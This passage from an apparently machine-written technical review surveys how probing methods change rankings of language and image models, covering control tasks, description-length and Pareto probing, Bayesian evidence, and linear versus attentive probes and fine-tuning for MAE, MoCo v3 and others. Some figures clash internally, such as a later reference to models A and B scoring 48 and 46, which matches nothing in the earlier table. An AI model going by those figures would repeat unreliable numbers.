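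Accuracy fell as linked words got further apart in the sentence and as links got deeper in the tree. In simple generated sentences, adding adverbs until the subject and verb were three words apart lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. For links with a head at depth 10 in the treebank, trained probes did about as well as the raw representations.

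A single prepositional phrase often led to a wrong tree. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the correct tree links "moves" to "mouse", but the polar probe tended to link it to "cat" as well. The error was more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. It was somewhat less common in BERT than in the left-to-right models. In 2019, the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gave more hopeful examples, in which BERT-large kept subjects and verbs close together despite the nouns between them, but it covered only a handful of sentences and did not claim that their trees were correct overall.

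These errors matter for rankings because the probes' training data consists mostly of links between neighbouring words. If the test sentences have the same mix, most of a model's score can come from these easy links, and differences between models on long links barely affect the totals. The 2025 study suggests that a test set with many long links would lower the left-to-right models' scores more than BERT's, at least for sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject.

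By contrast, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes did about as well on surprising words as on expected ones. They measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned it given the words before it. From this result they inferred that probes should generalise better to nonsense sentences than to sentences with long or deep links. Yet Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's nonsense sentences had lowered the perceptron probe's score by 15.4 points. The two results are compatible if the probes depend more on words being familiar than on their being predictable. A real word in an unlikely place still has a representation that reflects its meaning and word class, whereas a made-up word gives the model much less information.

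## Probe capacity, control tasks and the rankings they change

A trained probe can score well by memorising words. If "soup" is a noun in every training sentence, the probe can learn to map the vector for "soup" to "noun", even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech. A more flexible probe can memorise more, so a high score reveals less about the model. Researchers have proposed several corrections, which sometimes rank models and layers differently.

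### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, which sorts each word in the Penn Treebank into one of 45 classes, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Their control task used the same words and labels, but they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. "Soup" might always be labelled a past-tense verb. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

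They compared linear probes, which multiply a word's vector by a matrix and pick the label with the highest result, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP has one or more hidden layers in between, so it can combine features in more complicated ways. These are the results on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
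| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes tag parts of speech about equally well, but the large MLP can also memorise almost all the random labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a common way to restrain a probe, but it didn't reliably help. It lowered the selectivity of an MLP with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

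The flexible MLP probe also made its own kind of mistake, often tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name where the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was combining separate clues, the plural ending and the fact that the word is a name, into a category that the model itself may not represent.

They then compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained LSTM, which has random weights but reads the same word vectors as ELMo.

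| Representation | Accuracy, linear | Selectivity, linear | Accuracy, MLP | Selectivity, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, the first layer leads by 0.6 points on accuracy, but the second leads by 5.4 points on selectivity. The second layer's lead comes entirely from the control task, where the probe scores 71.2 on the first layer and 65.2 on the second. Words are harder to recognise from the second layer, which is further from the original word vectors. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggested that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from the probe recognising words rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

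The second layer's higher selectivity doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better. Selectivity falls when a probe can easily read word identity from a layer, even if the layer also represents every part of speech perfectly. The second layer could therefore be more selective only because word identity is harder to read from it.

On a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy with both types of probe. It was also slightly more selective with the simpler probe (6.7 to 6.2), but the second layer was more selective with the MLP (1.4 to −1.0). Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective across all probes, which these figures don't quite support.

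### Untrained networks that almost match trained ones

With the MLP probe, the untrained LSTM scores 0.1 points higher than ELMo's second layer, although the LSTM has learned nothing about how words combine. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) had already found that such results depend on how many sentences the probe is trained on.

They trained LSTMs on several tasks and used an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units to predict each word's supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how the word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the first layer of each network. The trained networks all learned from 63 million sentences, and the probe learned from 100%, 10% or 1% of its roughly 40,000 training sentences.

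| Network | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, both directions | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Language model, left to right | 84.5 | 81.8 | 76.2 |
| Autoencoder, trained to copy its input | 83.1 | 77.2 | 68.6 |
| Untrained | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| No network: each word's most common tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

With all the probe data, the untrained network beats both the left-to-right language model and the autoencoder. The left-to-right model is at a disadvantage because the encoders in this study read in both directions, but the autoencoder is not. With 1% of the data, the untrained network trails the two models by 15.3 and 7.7 points, respectively, and falls below the rule that gives each word its most common tag. The bidirectional language model comes first in every column, but its lead over the untrained network grows from 7.6 points with all the data to 23.0 with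 1%.

An untrained LSTM mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours in an arbitrary but fixed way. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough data could identify the neighbours and memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single vector, and the probes did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones.

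Repetition in the test data makes memorising easier. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, checked 17 datasets commonly used for probing. By their count, remembering labels from the training data was enough to classify 97% of the test words in the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech data. After they removed these words, a linear probe scored 83.3% on BERT and 24.8% on an untrained copy. Ordinary probes also clearly separated trained models from untrained ones on most of the other datasets after the repeated items were removed.

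In their results, switching from a linear probe to a more flexible MLP also reversed the order of two trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three of the 17 filtered datasets. These were the three smallest, with about 600 to 1,100 test items each before filtering, so chance may explain some of the swaps. On one of them, RoBERTa went from 1.8 points ahead of BERT to 8.3 behind, but both models had scored about 50% on a two-way choice with the linear probe, so the original lead meant very little.

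### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that probes should be simple. They defined the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label *T* and a representation *R*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be smaller than *H*(*T* | *R*), so subtracting that error from *H*(*T*) gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label.

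Suppose the initial uncertainty is 4 bits. A linear probe leaves an error of 1.0 bits and an MLP leaves 0.6, so the lower bounds are 3.0 and 3.4 bits. The true value can't be below 3.4, so the MLP gives the better estimate. On this view, weakening a probe has no benefit, and extracting a property is no different from learning the task.

The same theory makes it hard to compare models. A network computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and processing can't add information, so BERT's vectors contain at most as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence does. They contain exactly as much if BERT never gives the same vector to two words in different contexts. Two such vectors are almost certain to differ because their values are continuous, so in principle each vector identifies its sentence and position.

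This argument doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it applies to ELMo and also to an untrained network whose vectors are all different. With a perfect probe and unlimited data, all of these networks would tie. With real probes, the estimated gap between two models equals the true gap plus the difference between the two probes' shortfalls. If the true gap is zero, the ranking comes entirely from the shortfalls. Using the strongest probe improves each estimate but doesn't guarantee the right order.

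Pimentel and colleagues used probes to compare BERT with fixed word vectors, which ignore the sentence, in 11 languages. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than the fixed ones, because BERT's vector for a word also identifies the word. But the estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of the languages. For the labels of dependency links, the estimate was higher for BERT in every language they analysed, by at most 12%.

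They took the theoretical result as a reason to define "ease of extraction" more formally. If all the networks contain the same information, a useful ranking has to measure how easily a probe can extract it.

### Counting the bits a probe needs

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured this ease in bits. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the word vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs, but Bob must also obtain the probe.

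One solution is the online code. Alice sends a first small block of *t*₁ labels without any compression, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels in the next block),

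where *pᵢ* is the probability from the probe trained on the first *i* blocks.

Suppose there are eight labels and two classes, and the first two labels take 1 bit each to encode. With one representation, the probe then gives each remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, so those six take about 0.15 bits each and the total is 2.9 bits. With another representation, the probe gives the third and fourth labels a probability of only 0.5, so they also take 1 bit each. It reaches 0.9 from the fifth label on, and the total is 4.6 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second needed more labels to get there.

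The other solution is the variational code, in which Alice sends the probe itself. Its length is

KL(*β* ‖ *α*) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)].

The first term is the code length of the probe's weights, measured by how far their distribution after training, *β*, has moved from the one agreed beforehand, *α*. A probe that needs many precisely set weights therefore takes a longer code to send. The second term is the expected code length of the labels *y* given the vectors *x*.

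Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is the word vectors before any context is added. Code lengths are in kilobits, and sending all the labels uncompressed would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Selectivity | Variational code | Online code | Online code, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | −2.6 | 163 | 173 | 302 |
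| 1 | 97.5 | 5.6 | 85 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 7.9 | 103 | 115 | 717 |

Selectivity ranks layer 2 above layer 1, but both codes are shorter for layer 1. Code length also corrects an odd result for layer 0, where the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3) than on real parts of speech (93.7). The random labels took far more bits to encode because the probe had to memorise them one word at a time.

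The ranking of layers 1 and 2 depends on whether the measure penalises a layer for making words easy to recognise, not on whether it uses accuracy or bits. Subtracting the online code length for the real task from that for the control task gives 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, so layer 2 again ranks higher.

Voita and Titov also tried ten versions of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of various sizes, and found code length more stable than accuracy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra questioned whether measuring code length is necessary. In the classical theory, a model with *p* parameters fitted to *n* data points has a complexity term of about (*p*/2) log *n*. This term is the same whether the vectors come from a trained or an untrained network, so it can't help tell the two networks apart.

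But that formula requires far more data than parameters. The MLP in the table has a million weights between its two hidden layers alone, more than the 950,028 training labels, so the objection applies better to linear probes. Researchers still measure description length. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does so with the online code and notes that the variational code often gives looser estimates.

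### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Description length combines accuracy and effort into one number. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead proposes plotting the accuracy of many probes against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes together form a frontier. If one representation's frontier lies above another's everywhere, that representation is better at every level of complexity. If the frontiers cross, the ranking depends on how complex a probe one allows.

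In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results, the ranking of ELMo's second layer and an untrained LSTM depends on the probe. ELMo's second layer scores higher with the linear probe, 96.6 to 96.3, but lower with the MLP, 97.0 to 97.1. ELMo's first layer beats both with either probe. This compares only two probes, and the gaps are small, but someone who ran only the MLP would have ranked the untrained network above ELMo's trained second layer.

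To get a single score, *Pareto Probing* uses the hypervolume, which with two measures is the area under the frontier. The area grows without limit if complexity does, so the researcher must set a maximum, and that choice can affect the ranking as well. Suppose two representations have these accuracies with a probe of complexity 1 and a probe of complexity 6:

| | Complexity 1 | Complexity 6 | Area up to 10 | Area up to 20 |
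|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation A | 80 | 90 | 760 | 1,660 |
| Representation B | 85 | 88 | 777 | 1,657 |

For A, the area up to 10 is 80 × 5 + 90 × 4 = 760. B has the larger area when the maximum is 10, but A does when it is 20, because only the complex probe contributes to the area between 10 and 20.

### A separate probe for each representation

All these comparisons gave every representation the same probe or the same range of probes. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argued that a fair comparison should let each representation use the probe that suits it best. To choose that probe without rewarding memorisation, they used the Bayesian evidence:

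*p*(*π* | *τ*, *R*, *P*) = ∫ *p*(*π* | *f*) *p*(*f* | *h*, *P*) d*f*.

Here *τ* is the text, *h* the vectors that the representation *R* gives it, *π* the correct labels, and *f* the outputs of a probe of type *P*. In words, one draws an untrained probe of type *P* at random, notes the probability that it gives to all the correct labels, and averages over every possible draw. The score of a representation is the highest evidence that any type of probe achieves:

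score(*R*) = max over *P* of *p*(*π* | *τ*, *R*, *P*).

Scoring by evidence penalises both probes that are too simple and probes that are too flexible. Four words with two possible tags can be labelled in 16 ways. Suppose a simple probe can produce only four of these labellings and a flexible probe can produce all 16, each with equal probability. If the correct labelling is one of the simple probe's four, the simple probe's evidence is 1/4 and the flexible probe's is 1/16. Otherwise, the simple probe's evidence is 0 and the flexible probe's is still 1/16. A representation that lets the simple probe produce the correct labelling therefore scores 1/4, and one that requires the flexible probe scores 1/16, even though a trained flexible probe could label all four words correctly from either.

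Immer and colleagues applied this to 28 tasks. The single-word tasks were to predict part of speech, tense, number and case, and the word-pair tasks were to predict the label of the dependency link between the two words. These tasks were in English, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi, German and Chinese. Four more tasks used whole English sentences or passages, for example to decide whether one statement follows from another. The candidate probes were linear or had one or two hidden layers of 100 units, with varying penalties on large weights.

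The best probe differed between tasks and representations. For random vectors it was always linear, since they contain no structure for a more complex probe to extract. For fastText and BERT, the best probe usually had at least one hidden layer on the word and word-pair tasks. Random vectors did not beat trained ones on any task.

The evidence favoured fastText over multilingual BERT on tense and on every single-word task in Turkish. BERT was better on case in the other languages and on dependency labels in all of them. Turkish builds long words from chains of suffixes, which fastText's letter-based vectors may make easy to find. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's, so the result reflects how readily a probe can use the information. That is also what matters to someone with little training data.

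The language model T5 ranked first on all four sentence tasks, but on three of them the differences were generally small. On two of those three, the best probe was always linear and the evidence was hardly better than for random vectors. The probes may have been giving the most common answer regardless of the text, so we can learn little from these two tasks about how the models rank.

Giving each representation its best probe doesn't remove the interaction between model and method. In the earlier invented example of models A and B, B has the higher best score (48 to 46), while A has the higher average. The maximum measures how well each model can do, and the evidence puts all the probes on one scale. But the maximum still depends on which probes are in the set and on the distributions from which their weights are drawn.

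### Control tasks also depend on the model

Selectivity rests on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested that assumption with a probe that has no separate classifier. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word to be labelled, and it had to predict a special symbol that stood for the label. They kept the model frozen and trained only a prefix, the equivalent of 200 extra words, to steer it towards the task.

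They checked this method in two ways, by running it on an untrained GPT-2 and by giving it a control task. These are the results for parts of speech:

| Probe | Trained GPT-2 | Untrained GPT-2 | Difference | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 81.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 47.9 | 46.1 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 38.8 | 50.7 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

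The two checks lead to opposite conclusions about how much prompting learns by itself. On the untrained model, it barely beats the 12.6% that comes from always giving the most common label, so it seems to learn the least. But its selectivity is the lowest of the three, which suggests that it learns the most.

To resolve the contradiction, Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran the control task on the untrained model too. Prompting's score fell from 74.5% on the trained model to 7.7% on the untrained one, the MLP's from 69.6% to 45.7%, and the linear probe's from 48.8% to 35.8%. If the control task measured only the probe, these scores should have stayed about the same. A probe has to recognise a word before it can recall its random label, and a trained model makes words easier to recognise. Prompting depends on this most, because it works through the model's own layers.

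Hewitt and Liang's results imply the same thing, since the linear probe's control score differed between ELMo's two layers. Subtracting the control score can therefore reverse a ranking for reasons unrelated to grammar.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways to control a probe. That argument concerns estimates of information, so the accuracies for GPT-2 don't strictly refute it. But a researcher choosing a probe would reach opposite conclusions from the two checks in the table.

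The choice of probe also changed where in GPT-2 each of the five properties seemed to be. With the MLP, parts of speech were in the lowest layers on average, and coreference, which links a pronoun to what it refers to, was in the highest. With prompting, parts of speech were in the highest layers, and semantic roles (who did what to whom) were in the lowest. The MLP learned how much weight to give each layer, whereas for prompting Li, Cotterell and Sachan removed a third of the attention heads and counted those left in each layer. This difference in method can't fully explain why the orders disagree, because the linear probe, with the same kind of pruning as prompting, put the properties in a third order.

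### How much a feature shapes the representation

Even a perfectly controlled probe shows only that a property is readable, and a property can be easy to read while accounting for very little of what a layer contains. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore reversed the direction of probing. Their encoding probe starts from known features of a text or recording and uses linear regression to predict the model's vectors. The error measure is the unexplained variance *U*, the squared prediction error divided by the total variance of the vectors. They then leave out one group of features and fit the regression again:

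contribution of a feature = *U*(all the others) − *U*(all features).

Because the other features stay in the regression, a feature gets credit only for what they can't explain.

In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. With the encoding probe, however, speaker identity contributed less than either the speech sounds or acoustic features such as pitch, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that speaker identity matters more to the model. After the model was fine-tuned to recognise speakers, its top layers represented almost nothing but the speaker, yet an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers well above the baseline.

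The method can also help test whether probes for grammar detect only word identity. Shen, Bentum and colleagues applied it to BERT, using fastText vectors to represent the words and an automatic parser to supply the syntactic features. The word vectors contributed more, but leaving out the syntactic features also raised the unexplained variance, so BERT's representations reflect more than the words alone. However, the syntactic features included each word's position and the length of the sentence, so part of their contribution may come from word order rather than grammar.

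An encoding probe gives more weight to whatever varies most in the model's vectors, which need not be what the model uses to produce its output. A feature described by more numbers also tends to explain more of that variation. When Shen, Bentum and colleagues tested wav2vec2 with word vectors compressed from 100 numbers to 25, the measured contribution of the words fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. They therefore advise caution in ranking features and put more trust in comparing the same feature across models. In that comparison, BERT, RoBERTa and the more recent ModernBERT gave similar results.

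## Image models ranked by linear probe and by fine-tuning

Rankings of image models can also depend on how much of the network a scoring method retrains. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared their masked autoencoder (MAE) with MoCo v3, an earlier network of the same size. MoCo v3 led by 1.8 percentage points under a linear probe, which trains only a small classifier on top of the frozen network, but MAE led by the same margin under fine-tuning, which trains the whole network.

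### Two ways to learn from unlabelled photographs

Both models are Vision Transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into square patches, usually 196, and computes a vector for each. It also computes a vector called the class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. The base size, ViT-B, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and the large size, ViT-L, has 24 layers and 304 million parameters.

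MoCo v3 learns by contrast. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, took two random crops of each image and trained the network to give them similar vectors, while giving crops of other images different ones. For a crop with vector *q*, the loss is

−log [exp(*q*·*k*⁺/*τ*) / (exp(*q*·*k*⁺/*τ*) + Σ exp(*q*·*k*⁻/*τ*))],

where *k*⁺ comes from the other crop of the same image, each *k*⁻ comes from a different image, and *τ* is a constant. A small extra network computes these vectors from the class token, so training pushes that one token to summarise the image.

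MAE hides a random 75% of the patches. An encoder processes the visible ones, and a smaller decoder uses its output to predict the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches and has no term for the class token. After training, He and colleagues kept only the encoder.

Researchers usually score such models by how accurately they sort the photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 categories. Four methods are common:

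| Method | What it trains | How it labels an image |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k-NN) | Nothing | Takes a vote among the *k* labelled images with the closest vectors |
| Linear probe | A linear classifier | Multiplies one summary vector by a matrix and picks the highest result |
| Attentive probe | A linear classifier and a rule for combining patches | Weights the patch vectors, adds them up, then classifies the sum |
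| Fine-tuning | The classifier and the whole network | Uses the retrained network |

### The order changes at both sizes

These are the published ImageNet accuracies:

| | ViT-B, linear | ViT-B, fine-tuned | ViT-L, linear | ViT-L, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| MAE | 68.0 | 83.6 | 75.8 | 85.9 |
| Random starting parameters | – | 82.3 | – | 82.6 |

The last row is a baseline, a ViT-B trained from random parameters on only the labelled images. It reaches 82.3, so most of a fine-tuned score comes from the labels. MAE's fine-tuned lead of 0.4 points at this size is small, since Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same training run often changed the accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The reversal is more convincing for ViT-L, where MAE beats the ViT-L baseline by 3.3 points and MoCo v3 beats it by 1.5.

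MAE was trained for 1,600 passes through the training images and MoCo v3 for 300. This difference probably didn't decide the result, since MoCo v3 had stopped improving by 300 passes at the large size, and its training took longer (36 hours, against 31 for MAE on the same hardware). MAE also scored higher after fine-tuning on other tasks. With ViT-L, it scored 53.3 to MoCo v3's 49.3 on object detection and 53.6 to 49.1 on labelling every pixel of a scene.

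### Retraining a few layers

Kaiming He and colleagues also tried partial fine-tuning, which retrains the last few layers and freezes the rest. A ViT-L version of MAE with half the usual training scored 73.5% under the linear probe, 4.1 points below MoCo v3. Retraining half of the last layer raised its score to 79.1%, and retraining the whole layer raised it to 81.0%. MAE was ahead of MoCo v3 whenever at least one layer was retrained, and it led by 2.6 points when four were.

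With all 24 layers retrained, this MAE scored 84.9, only 0.8 points above MoCo v3's published score. Its lead was larger when only some of the layers were retrained, plausibly because full fine-tuning can change every layer of either network, so the pretrained weights matter less.

A single layer of ViT-L has about 12.6 million parameters, compared with about one million in the linear classifier, so partial fine-tuning is also a much larger probe. The extra capacity is the same for both models, but MAE gained more from it. The training recipe used by He and colleagues also differed between the two methods. Their linear probe used few random changes to the images and no regularisation, while partial fine-tuning used a good deal of both, so the first jump may be partly due to the recipe.

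Kaiming He and colleagues concluded that MAE's features are strong but non-linear. For example, suppose two features are each +1 or −1, and an image shows a dog when they are equal. No linear classifier can label all four combinations correctly, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

### How each model stores the category

Non-linear features are one explanation for MAE's low linear score. Another is that the information is spread over the patches and the class token fails to collect it. Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024, *Beyond [cls]*) tested the second explanation by measuring where the class token directs its attention. MAE's class token attended mostly to itself and spread the rest of its attention almost evenly over the patches. The entropy of that spread was close to the maximum, which for 196 patches is ln 196, or about 5.28. The class tokens of MoCo v3 and similar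 models concentrated on fewer patches, and so did MAE's after fine-tuning.

They then replaced the class token with a weighted sum of the token vectors *zᵢ*. The weight of each is

*sᵢ* = exp(*t*(*zᵢ*)) / Σ exp(*t*(*zⱼ*)),

where *t* is a linear function that the probe learns together with the classifier. Suppose an image has four patches, one of a dog and three of grass. A plain average gives the dog a weight of 0.25. If *t* is 2 for the dog and 0 for the grass, the dog's weight rises to 0.71. For ViT-B, this adds just 769 parameters to a classifier that already has 769,000.

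| Summary of the image, ViT-B | MAE | MoCo v3 | MoCo v3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the patches | 65.8 | 71.1 | 5.3 |
| Class token | 67.8 | 75.1 | 7.3 |
| Learned weights for the patches | 71.6 | 75.1 | 3.5 |

The learned weights closed about half of the gap between the class tokens. They don't change the vectors, so the improvement must come from better selection. Non-linear features may account for some of the remaining 3.5 points. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) supports the idea that the information is spread out. In a 12-layer MAE, even single-patch vectors began to cluster by category around layers 9 and 10.

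Increasing the depth of MAE's decoder from one layer to eight raised ViT-L's linear probe score from 65.5 to 73.5, but barely changed its fine-tuned score, which went from 84.8 to 84.9. He et al. explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels. A deeper decoder does more of this reconstruction, which leaves more abstract features at the end of the encoder, where the linear probe is applied. Fine-tuning can adapt the encoder's last layers, so its score depends less on decoder depth.

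The test images may also favour contrastive training. *Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) points out that ImageNet's labelled objects are mostly near the centre of the photograph, and that random crops usually include the centre. Contrastive training may therefore teach a network to attend to the region that the label describes. If so, part of MoCo v3's lead under linear probing comes from how well its training suits this dataset.

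### Better pooling narrows the gap

An attentive probe usually learns several sets of patch weights. The probe in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) learns 32 query vectors by default. Each query *uⱼ* scores every patch by its dot product with the patch vector, and an exponential formula like the one above turns the scores into weights. One query might give the most weight to patches showing beaks, and another to patches showing tails. The probe applies each set of weights to a different slice of the transformed patch vectors and joins the results into one vector for the linear classifier.

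The table compares ViT-B versions of MAE, DINO and BEiT v2. Like MoCo v3, DINO learns to match different crops of one image, but it isn't trained to make the representations of different images differ. BEiT v2 is a masked model that predicts features computed by another trained network instead of pixels.

| Model | k-NN | Linear | Attentive | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
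| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| BEiT v2 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |

DINO's lead over MAE shrinks from 30.0 points with k-NN to 9.6 with the linear probe and 2.2 with the attentive one, and only fine-tuning puts MAE ahead. *Context Autoencoder* reports a similar narrowing for MoCo v3, which led MAE by 8.4 points under a linear probe and 2.8 under an attentive one. Better pooling therefore closes most of the gap but doesn't reverse the order of either pair.

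A masked model can still do well on a linear probe. BEiT v2 beats DINO by 1.7 points with a linear probe but trails it by 1.3 with k-NN. *Stare at What You See* (2022) collected linear-probe scores from the original publications, and BEiT v2 (80.1) again beat DINO (78.2) and MoCo v3 (76.7). MAE's weakness seems to come partly from predicting pixels rather than from masking itself.

Attentive probing reorders some models that were already close. The network in *Context Autoencoder*, another masked model, went from 5.8 points behind MoCo v3 under the linear probe to 0.1 ahead under the attentive one. *Attention, Please!* highlights two more cases. MAE overtakes BYOL by 0.5 points, but BYOL is a convolutional network, so the two differ in more than training method. CAPI, a masked model, trails CLIP by 0.8 points under the linear probe and leads by 0.2 under the attentive one. CLIP was trained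 on captioned web images, and CAPI on ImageNet itself.

Its results show a larger swap between two models that are still widely known. At the large size, DINOv2 leads SigLIP, which also learned from captioned images, by 85.2 to 84.1 under the linear probe, but SigLIP leads by 86.1 to 85.6 under the attentive probe. The linear comparison was uneven because the probe used DINOv2's class token but a plain average of SigLIP's patches. The same problem affects their successors, DINOv3 and SigLIP2. DINOv3 leads by 1.4 points under the linear probe and by 0.1 under the attentive one.

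Parameter count alone does not explain why attentive probes score higher than linear probes on MAE. With ViT-B, an attentive probe with slightly more than 200,000 parameters reached 70.3, while the linear probe reached 67.7 with almost four times as many.

### Nearest neighbours and the scale of features

Nearest-neighbour scoring is sensitive to the scale of each feature, even though it involves no training. Suppose one feature varies by 10 with the brightness of a photograph and another differs by 1 between cats and dogs. The first can add 100 to a squared distance and the second only 1, so brightness determines which images count as neighbours. A linear classifier can avoid this by giving brightness a weight near zero. In line with this, *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) found that removing information about patch position from the features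 barely changed linear accuracy.

In *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026) compared a base-size and a large MAE on five collections of satellite and aerial images. On all five, the base model scored higher with k-NN, by 1.4 to 10.0 points, but the large one scored higher with the linear probe, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. This may be partly because they rescaled every feature for the linear probe but not for k-NN. The ranking also depends on the data, since the large MAE beats the base one on ImageNet with k-NN too, by 58.2 to 46.1.

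The choice of probing method also affected the paper's main question, whether training on satellite images helps. SatMAE is a masked autoencoder trained on satellite images. On RSICD, one of the five collections, it scored 9.3 points higher than the ordinary MAE with k-NN but 2.6 points lower with the linear probe.

### Rankings over many models

The pairs above could be exceptions. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) looked for a general pattern in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, scoring 26 models on ImageNet and eleven other datasets. They measured agreement between methods by Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means that two methods rank the models in the same order. On ImageNet, k-NN and linear probing agreed almost perfectly after the features were rescaled, with a correlation of 0.99. Full fine-tuning had the lowest average correlation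 of the five methods they compared, at 0.79.

Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *geo-eval-harness*, found much less agreement between k-NN and linear probing across 100 models tested on satellite and aerial images. Switching from k-NN to the linear probe raised scores by 15.3 points on average, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.60. That correlation is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so about one pair in five switched order. A Kendall correlation of 0.60 usually corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.8, so the difference in statistics explains only part of the gap from 0.99. The k-NN test used plain Euclidean distance, so feature scale may explain some of the rest.

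Many of these swaps may mean little. When Lehmann and colleagues compared pairs of their ten best classification models on the same dataset, the 95% confidence intervals overlapped 73% of the time. Models with overlapping intervals can still differ, but if two models this close swap places, that is weak evidence that either method is wrong.

How well the two methods agree also depends on which models are compared. *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020) compared contrastive networks of various sizes and found that linear and fine-tuned accuracy rose together. Kaiming He and colleagues compared versions of MAE and called the two measures largely uncorrelated. For example, training MAE to predict codes from another network instead of pixels raised its fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 85.3% but lowered its linear accuracy from 73.5% to 71.6%.

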